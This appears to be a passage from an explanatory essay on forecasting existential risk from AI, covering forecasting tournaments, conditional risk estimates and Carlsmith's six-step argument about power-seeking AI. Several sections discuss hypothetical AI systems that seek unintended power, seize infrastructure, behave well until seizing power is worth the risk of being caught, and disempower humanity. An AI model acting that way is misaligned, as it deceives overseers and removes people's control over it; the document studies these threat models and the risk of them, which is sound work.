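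Someone who can't decide between the reference classes might average their estimates, but the highest estimate then largely determines the result. Giving the species comparison a weight of only 1% adds 0.8 percentage points, nearly seven times the sceptics' whole estimate. A sceptic can still reach an estimate as low as 0.12%. For example, they might assume a 10% chance that AI far surpasses humans by 2100, a 10% chance that it would then treat people as *Homo sapiens* treated its rivals, and a 10% chance that it would complete the extinction by 2100. Multiplying 83% by these three chances gives 0.08%. But this is a theoretical argument with several steps, the kind the sceptics said they distrusted.

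### Long arguments against base rates

The concerned group was more willing to let such arguments override a base rate. A typical one is that companies will build AI that far exceeds humans and has goals, and that developers don't know how to make those goals safe. Almost any goal would give the AI a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, so people would lose control and probably die.

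The sceptics' main objection was that every step can fail. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is only 33%. At 50% each, it is 3%. People also find a detailed story more convincing than its probability justifies. When the institute asked concerned participants to summarise the sceptics' case, one, Stella, wrote that long arguments built on vague concepts such as "intelligence" are often wrong.

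A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post argued that if an argument fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records, this is strong evidence that it isn't good enough. The commenter also thought AI safety researchers were at greater risk of bias, because they are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. The warning is fair, but the appeal to forecasting records assumes that skill on questions that resolve within a year or two carries over to a question about 2100.

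The concerned group's best reply was that multiplying steps can also produce a high probability of disaster. If survival requires five things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the chance of disaster is 67%. Teshi, another concerned participant, observed that sceptics treat survival as the default and multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to extinction, while concerned people treat disaster as the default and multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to survival. Each calculation assumes a default, so neither can show which default is correct.

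Another commenter offered an innocent explanation for the difference in style. People who predict a break with the past have to explain why it will happen, while people who expect continuity can point to the record. So the concerned group may rely on long arguments because its conclusion requires them, not because it likes such arguments in general. A third reader asked whether the group's members reason this way about other subjects. Doing so only for AI would look like special pleading. The institute hopes to study this, but the collaboration covered only AI.

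A theoretical argument can weaken a base rate much more easily than it can supply a new number. Humanity's 300,000 years without smarter machines are weak evidence about a century with them, and that point alone is a good reason not to be confident in 0.03%. Reaching 25% requires the rest of the argument, including claims about the goals of systems that nobody had built in 2023, and each person has to judge how likely those claims are.

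Disagreement at this level is hard to resolve by argument. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people who start with the same prior probabilities can't knowingly disagree about a probability. The two groups started with different ones. They had chosen different reference classes before the project began, and eight weeks of discussion produced little new evidence about AI that could have overridden that choice.

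### One evening at Harvard

People with less settled views can change them much faster. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people who filled in the same survey before and after the event.

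Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and six moved down. The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range (50% to 70% using the midpoints), which overstates the change.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
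| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, people's familiarity with the subject had no clear relationship with their estimates. Afterwards, those who knew less tended to be more worried. The result for experts is weak because only two people changed their answers.

The study has other limits besides its self-selected audience. About half of the roughly 180 people in the room are missing from the matched sample. Some respondents may have felt they should give a higher answer after listening to Soares, who is a co-author. Nobody asked the respondents again weeks later, so it is unclear whether the change lasted.

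The results of the Harvard survey and the long collaboration differ partly because the studies used different forms. All 11 sceptics in the collaboration would have ticked "under 5%" on the Harvard survey both before and after their eight weeks, including the one who had multiplied an estimate by a hundred. But the results are also consistent, because three-quarters of the Harvard respondents who already knew a great deal about the arguments didn't change their answer, and the people in the collaboration had mostly formed their views before it began.

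A newcomer who hears a good argument for the first time should change their estimate, so a quick change isn't a sign of gullibility. Because everyone in the Harvard study heard the same talk, its results can't separate the force of the argument from the effect of the speaker. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning newcomers to hear either Soares or an equally capable sceptic. If the sceptic's listeners lowered their estimates by as much as Soares's listeners raised theirs, a newcomer's estimate would mostly reflect whom they had heard last.

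## Forecasts that have been scored

Eight weeks of argument hardly changed either side's views, but people who disagree about 2100 also make short-term forecasts that can be checked. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the participants' 2022 forecasts with these outcomes.

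### Good forecasters and simple rules

Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly the 3rd percentile.

Individual participants still failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many questions suited these rules because they asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change would also be right about human extinction every time until extinction occurred.

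Combining forecasts helped more than expertise did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. Taking the median works because people's errors partly cancel out, so it helps little when everyone errs in the same direction, as they did about AI.

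### Both groups underestimated AI

Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The fourth test was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

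| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A single surprise about language models could have caused all four misses. But both groups were too cautious every time, and the superforecasters were much more so.

In climate technology, both groups overestimated progress, and the experts' errors were larger. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about technology in both fields, which made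 their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better record on AI may therefore reflect optimism as well as knowledge.

More recent forecasts look similar. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. In a period of rapid progress, though, the boldest forecasters will look best whether or not they have good reasons, and equally bold forecasts about carbon capture would have scored terribly.

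Accuracy on the 38 questions had no clear relationship with beliefs about existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is a limited test of forecasts about AI, because the accuracy score also includes questions on subjects such as hydrogen prices and bioweapons. With only 38 questions, luck also affects each person's score, which would hide a modest relationship. Still, neither the worried nor the unworried participants can claim that the better forecasters agree with them.

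### A solved problem and an open question

In 2025, the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel made a forecast that is proving hard to score. The panel estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematics problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the forecast.

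The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median forecasts from 277 experts of 10%, 20% and 60%. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least 50% for 2030 and another quarter giving 10% or less.

AI solved two of the problems within about 15 months. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of 10,000 AI agents had resolved the Navier-Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with Anthropic's model Claude. Yet the forecasts for 2027 may still prove "right".

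*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) counts the answer as "yes" if the Clay institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. To count as substantial, AI's contribution must be original and important, and a majority of five specialist mathematicians must agree that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI. The answer is "no" if there are no credible reports from Clay.

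MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the Clay institute will consider a solution only after two years of publication and general acceptance by mathematicians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who co-wrote the panel's report, reasons that a "yes" for 2027 would therefore need a solution published by the end of 2025. He gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040 on that basis.

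But the panel's terms require a report that someone has found a solution, and they don't mention a prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement of the Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance". It also says that people still have to understand the proof, and it defends Clay's "unhurried" evaluation. The forecasting institute could accept a statement like this as a credible report or wait for a formal verdict.

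If it waits, the 2027 question will resolve as "no", and the experts' median of 10% will get a Brier score of 0.01 and Mayland's 2% a score of 0.0004, where 0 is perfect. If it accepts an early statement and the five mathematicians agree about the AI's part, the question will resolve as "yes" and the scores will be 0.81 and 0.96, where 1 is the worst possible. The same mathematics could therefore produce either pair of scores. Delay could also affect the 2030 question, since Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003 and Clay didn't announce the award until 2010.

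The experts' 10% reflected more than their beliefs about what AI could do, because some who gave low numbers cited the two-year rule. Others argued that the problems needed deep conceptual breakthroughs beyond the reach of current AI, and they were wrong about that whatever Clay decides. Many who gave high numbers relied on a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. A rival company solved one about 20 months after he said this.

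Past accuracy on other subjects wasn't much help here. Murphy and colleagues had earlier accuracy scores for some members of the public, and the less accurate ones tended to expect faster progress on this question. The relationship was weak, but it meant that the less accurate people tended to be closer to what AI went on to do.

### How the panel changed its mind

In April and May 2026, the panel again answered a question from its first survey about how much AI will affect society by 2040. On the question's scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times.

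| Group | Mean in 2025 | Mean in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed about half the gap. The changes were modest overall, since 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

The same survey asked when AGI would arrive, defining it as an affordable system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, the medians were 2046 for experts and 2060 for superforecasters. The experts appear to have moved four years later and the superforecasters 13 years earlier, but different people answered and the definitions differ. It still seems clear that superforecasters no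 longer expect advanced AI later than experts do.

The 2050 date is also conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. If that happens, the experts put a 50% chance on 2050 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier. For someone with exactly these views, the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057.

AI had nearly reached the level in one of the panel's forecasts before the survey closed. The experts' median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Less than three weeks later, METR measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel also answered before AI solved the two Millennium problems, so its views may have shifted again.

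### How much evidence separates 0.38% from 3%

Better records on AI will accumulate, but they can't easily show which long-range risk estimate is right. Take the tournament's medians for extinction caused by AI, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, and suppose 2100 arrives and AI hasn't killed everyone. The superforecasters had given this outcome 99.62% and the experts 97%. By Bayes' rule, the result should shift the odds in the superforecasters' favour by the ratio of the two:

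0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.027

Someone who started out undecided between the two figures would end up 50.7% confident in the lower one, after waiting 78 years.

Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 113 non-events, because 1.027ⁿ = 20 when n = ln 20 / ln 1.027. This assumes that the events are independent, that the same pair of probabilities applies to each, and that none occurs. Even if 0.38% were exactly right, there would be only a 65% chance that none of the 113 events occurred.

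The problem is worse for nearer dates, because the probabilities are smaller. The table shows the same calculation for the tournament's other median forecasts of disasters caused by AI.

| Event that doesn't happen | Superforecasters | AI experts | Shift in the odds | Non-events needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 1.11 | 29 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 1.027 | 113 |
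| Global catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 1.0034 | 880 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 1.0002 | about 15,000 |

Sceptics sometimes treat each year without a disaster as a point in their favour. They are right, but it is a tiny point.

Forecasts of other rare events could provide enough cases to score, if the same people disagreed about a hundred of them as much as they do about AI catastrophe. Scoring those forecasts would be a good way to test whether AI experts exaggerate small probabilities in general, though the result might not apply to their forecasts about AI.

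Questions about AI progress separate the groups much faster. Multiplying the probabilities for the four tests, which treats the results as independent, shows that the experts gave the combined outcome about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were really one surprise, the factor is closer to three, which is still stronger evidence than a century of survival would provide. The tournament also asked forecasters whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by a factor of nine.

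### Speed and danger

Forecasters who badly underestimated AI's progress may also have underestimated its risks. The superforecasters' low risk estimates rested partly on the expectation that AI would change the world slowly, and fast progress leaves governments and companies less time to make it safe. Someone who gave AI a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold that it then won should also be less sure of their other low probabilities about AI.

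How much this should change an estimate of extinction risk depends on what the superforecasters got wrong. Suppose they were wrong only about when advanced AI would arrive, and should have said 2046, like the experts, instead of 2060. That would leave 54 years of danger before 2100 instead of 40, and if the yearly risk stayed the same, their 0.38% would rise to about 0.5%. To get near 3%, they would also have to raise their estimate of how dangerous the technology is once it exists.

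An error in timing would matter more for the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, whose median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450. If that date turned out to be centuries too late, their risk estimates for 2100 could rise a great deal. Test scores provide little evidence about the date, because an AI system can win a gold medal in mathematics long before anyone lets it run a power grid.

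Mayland compares AI's capabilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. He expected driverless cars to provide 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expected 7.3%. The result will be more relevant to the sceptics' case than another mathematics prize, because it depends on regulators, factories and city streets as well as software.

The opposite argument, that speed of progress and danger are separate questions, also has some support. The superforecasters on the 2026 panel expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did, yet 70% of them thought AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 58% of the experts. People can therefore expect powerful AI soon without expecting a disaster. But someone who expects a positive effect overall can still see a 3% chance of extinction, and people's answers about speed and danger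 can still be related.

On balance, the scored forecasts give good reason to distrust risk estimates that depend on slow AI progress, but little reason to adopt any particular higher number. Asking the same people how large the risk would be at different speeds of progress separates speed from danger more directly. The panel answered questions of this kind in its next survey, in May and June 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes.

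## Conditional forecasts and estimates built in stages

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe if the technology advances slowly, and how likely if it advances rapidly. Each answer is a conditional probability, the probability of an event assuming that something else is true.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year project. Murphy and colleagues say that experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer a survey every month. The experts aren't all AI researchers. In the panel's second survey, in 2025, the institute counted 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. If the ninth survey had a similar mix, more than half of its experts were economists or policy researchers.

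In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for the experts.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The figures for 2100 differ by a factor of five, although the scenarios describe only the years up to 2030. AI that is only an assistant in 2030 could still surpass people in 2045. Someone who sees a 70% chance of AI surpassing people before 2100 in the slow scenario, but puts the risk in that scenario at 2%, must think that AI which arrives late carries a risk of about 3% at most, compared with 10% if it arrives by 2030. The panelists' written explanations fit this view, since both optimists and pessimists named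 the shorter time to adapt as a danger of fast progress. But asking people about both scenarios invites them to give different answers, which may have widened the gap.

Slowing AI down wouldn't necessarily cut the risk from 10% to 2%. Rapid progress is more likely when companies and governments are racing each other, and racing is dangerous in itself. A forecaster who assumes rapid progress will therefore assume more racing too. If a government slowed progress without ending the race, the risk might fall by much less.

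AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100 without assuming any particular speed of AI progress. That is higher than the panel's estimate assuming rapid progress. The most likely reason is that different kinds of people answered.

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute also calculated AI's share of that risk for each person, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. These shares depend on what each person counts as caused by AI. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others saw the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right.

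### The law of total probability

Conditional forecasts don't give the overall risk until someone says how likely each condition is. If progress must be either rapid (R) or slow (S), the law of total probability gives the chance of a catastrophe (C):

P(C) = P(C | R) × P(R) + P(C | S) × P(S)

The vertical bar means "given". Take someone who shares the median expert's figures for 2100 and thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid progress and a 75% chance of slow progress:

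0.10 × 0.25 + 0.02 × 0.75 = 0.025 + 0.015 = 0.04

Suppose someone gives rapid AI progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Their overall estimate of the risk is then 4%. The 25% is only an example. The panel's earlier figure of 23% for rapid progress can't replace it, because that was a prediction of how panelists would vote. Progress could also fall between the two scenarios, which adds a third term to the calculation. If the same person gave 25% to rapid, 50% to moderate and 25% to slow progress, and put the risk with moderate progress at 4%, the total would be 5%.

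The person in the first example could truthfully give three different figures: a 2% risk if AI advances slowly, a 10% risk if it advances rapidly, and a 4% risk overall. If one expert says 2% and another says 10%, readers can't tell whether the two disagree unless they know what each estimate assumes.

Some forecasters list the inputs to this calculation. In notes published by the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024), one forecaster gives a 40% chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years, and a 70% chance that AI causes a million deaths if it does arrive and 20% if it doesn't. The total is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40, and 28 of those 40 percentage points come from the case where superintelligence arrives. The forecaster points out that the 70% includes wars fought with AI and so overlaps with the group's separate estimate for war, which means that adding the two estimates would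 count some wars twice.

The law applies to one person's beliefs, and the medians of a group need not obey it. Here are three imaginary panelists.

| Panelist | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 1% | 5% | 1.4% |
| Ben | 25% | 2% | 50% | 14% |
| Carla | 60% | 8% | 10% | 9.2% |
| Median | 25% | 2% | 10% | 9.2% |

All three follow the law exactly. But putting the medians from the first three columns into the formula gives 4%, while the median of their overall risks is 9.2%. The panelist in the middle on one question isn't in the middle on the others. So the panel's median conditional risks don't determine its median overall risk, even when combined with a good estimate of how likely rapid progress is.

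### Conditions that disappear from the headline

Many questions about AI risk include a condition that people leave out when they quote the answer. The most common condition is that human-level AI exists, as in the AI Impacts question about long-run outcomes. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use separate symbols for the unconditional and conditional probabilities. They write p(doom) for the probability of human extinction, typically within this century, and p(doom|TAI) for the probability of extinction after the arrival of transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. They give p(doom|TAI) no deadline, so it may also cover a longer period.

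Another condition is that AI development continues without interference, or "unimpeded" in the Harvard poll's wording. This excludes bans, wars, chip shortages and anything else that might stop companies from building more powerful systems. Suppose someone thinks unimpeded development has a 50% chance of ending in disaster, but also sees a 40% chance that something will stop it in time. Their estimate of the overall risk is 0.6 × 50%, or 30%, if stopping it removes the danger.

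People may also assume that nobody reacts to warnings, even when this isn't part of the question. Someone who pictures superintelligence in a world with today's laws and safety methods is making that assumption. A person who expects laws and safety methods to improve as AI advances will give a lower probability, even if the two agree about how dangerous the technology is.

### Forecasting how people will respond

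An unconditional probability of catastrophe is partly a forecast of what governments, companies and the public will do. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy, describes how they might respond if AI systems first caused smaller disasters by stealing money or seizing control of infrastructure. Companies might recall products, and governments might pass laws, sign international agreements or even ban some systems worldwide. Carlsmith compares this to the way countries such as the US cut back nuclear power after accidents.

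He also gives reasons why the response could fail. AI might improve so quickly that people have little time to learn from accidents. Safe systems might cost more or do less, putting careful companies at a disadvantage. An AI system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, until seizing power was worth the risk of being caught.

The panel's ninth survey asked about some of these events. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the median member of the public. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access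 to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension doesn't count for the forecast because the models had already been released, but it shows that governments can act quickly.

Some panelists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any disaster killed 10% of humanity. For them, a high chance of a serious accident is consistent with a low chance of a global catastrophe, and may even be part of the reason that chance is low.

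Two people can agree about the technology and still give very different probabilities of catastrophe, only because they disagree about how governments will respond. Suppose both think the risk is 20% if governments do little and 2% if they act strongly. If one person thinks strong action is 90% likely and the other thinks it is 10% likely, their overall estimates will be 3.8% and 18.2%.

Publishing a forecast can also change the risk it estimates. With the same two conditional risks and a 50% chance of strong action, the overall risk is 11%. If publishing that figure alarms governments and raises the chance of strong action to 80%, the risk falls to 5.6%. The published figure is then too high, even though the forecaster made no mistake. A low forecast could raise the risk by reassuring people who would otherwise have acted. This makes forecasts even harder to judge afterwards, because humanity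 might survive partly thanks to an alarming forecast.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith broke the risk into six steps and estimated each one separately. His report covers only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. It concerns "APS systems", which make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion.

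The table gives the original figures from 2021. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying the probabilities up to and including a given step gives the chance of reaching it.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
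| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith stopped at 80% for incentives because specialised systems, which don't plan or understand their wider situation, could do most of the work people want from AI. He gave serious damage 65% partly because he expected a good number of alarming failures before a very expensive one, so this step happens only if people don't respond well enough to them. He gave disempowerment only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human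 control.

On these figures, the risk is about 8% if APS systems become feasible by 2070 (5.1% divided by 65%). It rises to 38% if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage through unintended power-seeking (0.40 × 0.95).

Carlsmith considered his 5% estimate imprecise. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% with his mood and whatever he had been thinking about. With low or high figures for the steps, the total ranged from about 0.1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but his note doesn't give new figures for the steps.

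Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report, and Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects their estimates. They range from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares. Comparing estimates step by step helps show where such disagreements come from. Here are Thorstad's figures beside those of Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster.

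| Step | Thorstad | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible | 75% | 77% |
| Strong incentives | 20% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 0.1% | 75% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 90% |
| Humanity disempowered | 0.5% | 95% |
| Existential catastrophe | 98% | 98% |

Multiplying each column gives 0.00002% for Thorstad and 44% for Kokotajlo, which differ by a factor of about two million. The two researchers almost agree about when the technology will be feasible and how bad disempowerment would be. Most of the difference comes from their answers on how hard it is to make systems safe (a factor of 750) and whether the damage would spread to all of humanity (a factor of 190). Someone trying to narrow the gap would start with those two questions, but could not identify them from the overall percentages alone.

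### Small errors and linked steps

Multiplying the figures helps to locate a disagreement, but it can also make the total unreliable. If each of Carlsmith's first five figures were a fifth higher, the total would be 12.8% instead of 5.1%. If each were a fifth lower, it would be 1.7%. Errors in different directions partly cancel out, but a person who is too optimistic about one step is probably too optimistic about others.

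The steps also depend on each other, so the estimate for each one should assume that all the earlier ones have happened, which is hard to imagine properly. Suppose a forecaster thinks the world is equally likely to be careful or careless with AI. Each of three steps towards disaster has a 20% chance in a careful world and an 80% chance in a careless one. Without knowing which world this is, the forecaster would give each step on its own a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the correct answer is the average of 0.2³ and 0.8³, which is 26%.

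The forecaster's mistake was to estimate each step without taking the earlier ones into account. If the first step happens, this is probably a careless world, so the second should get 68%. If the second happens too, the third should get 76%. In Carlsmith's argument, someone estimating the chance that humanity loses all power has to assume that companies have already released dangerous systems and that warnings have failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. An estimate based on how governments usually respond to problems would be too low.

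Splitting a step into parts can lower the overall estimate even when the parts add no new information. Suppose someone gives a step 80%, then splits it into three parts and gives each one 85%, which feels cautious. The parts multiply to 61%, and each would need about 93% to match the original 80%. A commenter on Carlsmith's reviews made a similar point with trivial conditions, such as the universe not having destroyed itself yet. If people are too modest to go above 99%, ten such conditions will cut any estimate by about a tenth.

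Listing more routes to disaster tends to have the opposite effect. Amos Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler explained why in 1994 with a model called support theory. It assumes that people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. The support for a description, s, is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind, and people judge the probability of A as opposed to B to be

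P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Spelling out what a description includes usually raises the probability people give it, because it reminds them of cases they had overlooked. In one experiment, people gave an average probability of 58% that a death in the US was from natural causes. Others gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which adds up to 73% for the same deaths.

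A person's probability of AI catastrophe can change without the person learning anything new about AI. Suppose "AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" has a support of 9, which gives a probability of 10%. A list of routes to catastrophe, such as engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, might raise the support for "AI catastrophe" to 3 and the probability to 25%. A list of steps that all have to happen has the opposite effect, because it draws attention to the ways a catastrophe could be avoided. If it raises the support for "no AI catastrophe" from 9 to 19, the probability falls from 10% to 5%.

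Gregory Lewis made much the same point in the discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021). He wrote that a list of steps can mislead people, but so can a list of paths that each seem "not-too-improbable". This is a good reason to compare estimates from both kinds of list, though agreement wouldn't prove either right.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, coined "multiple-stage fallacy" for the way long chains of steps produce probabilities that are too low. According to this criticism, someone can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a moderate probability. The conclusion can also be true even if one of the steps is false. Carlsmith accepts this last point. For example, a company might release a dangerous system by accident, even if the system didn't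 look attractive to use. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for such cases.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, objected to how low the estimate was. An estimate of 5% means 95% confidence that this kind of catastrophe won't happen by 2070, which he called "an awful lot of confidence". He asked what evidence would raise the number further if the existing evidence wasn't enough. But he also acknowledged that if a claim has enough parts, and each is unlikely enough, someone can study it for years and still properly conclude that it is probably false, so a low number isn't evidence of a fallacy by itself.

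Carlsmith replied that an estimate with few steps can hide how many things have to happen, so the faults of his method don't show that another one is better. He also rewrote the argument in three steps and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The match is weak evidence that the number of steps doesn't matter, because he had tried to make the two versions consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps.

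Soares's answers, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, are more informative. He gave the same three steps 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. The difference between 5% and 77% comes mostly from his belief that safe systems will be very hard to build and that unsafe ones will almost certainly defeat humanity. It can't come from the number of steps, which is the same in both estimates. Soares did think 77% was probably a little too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy.

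Some reviewers' answers suggest that the fallacy is real but modest. Ben Garfinkel's six figures multiply to 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have predicted "closer to a couple percent". Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, well above the 44% his steps imply, and he cited the fallacy as a reason. But the direct guesses may not be more accurate than the products, since listing the steps might have revealed difficulties that the reviewers overlooked when guessing.

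Superforecasters produced a similar gap as a group. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked 21 of them to review the report, and Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives the results after discussion and later updates. Their medians for the six steps were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%. The fallacy could explain this, but the gap could also arise because the product of a group's medians for each step needn't equal its median for the whole argument.

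The superforecasters gave the first three steps higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the last three much lower ones. They put the final step at 40% because they doubted that permanent disempowerment would necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards that as largely an ethical question, on which good forecasters have no special authority. On a separate question, they put the risk from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6% if AGI arrives by 2070. That is six times their figure for Carlsmith's argument, but it assumes that AGI arrives, covers another 130 years, and doesn't require all six steps.

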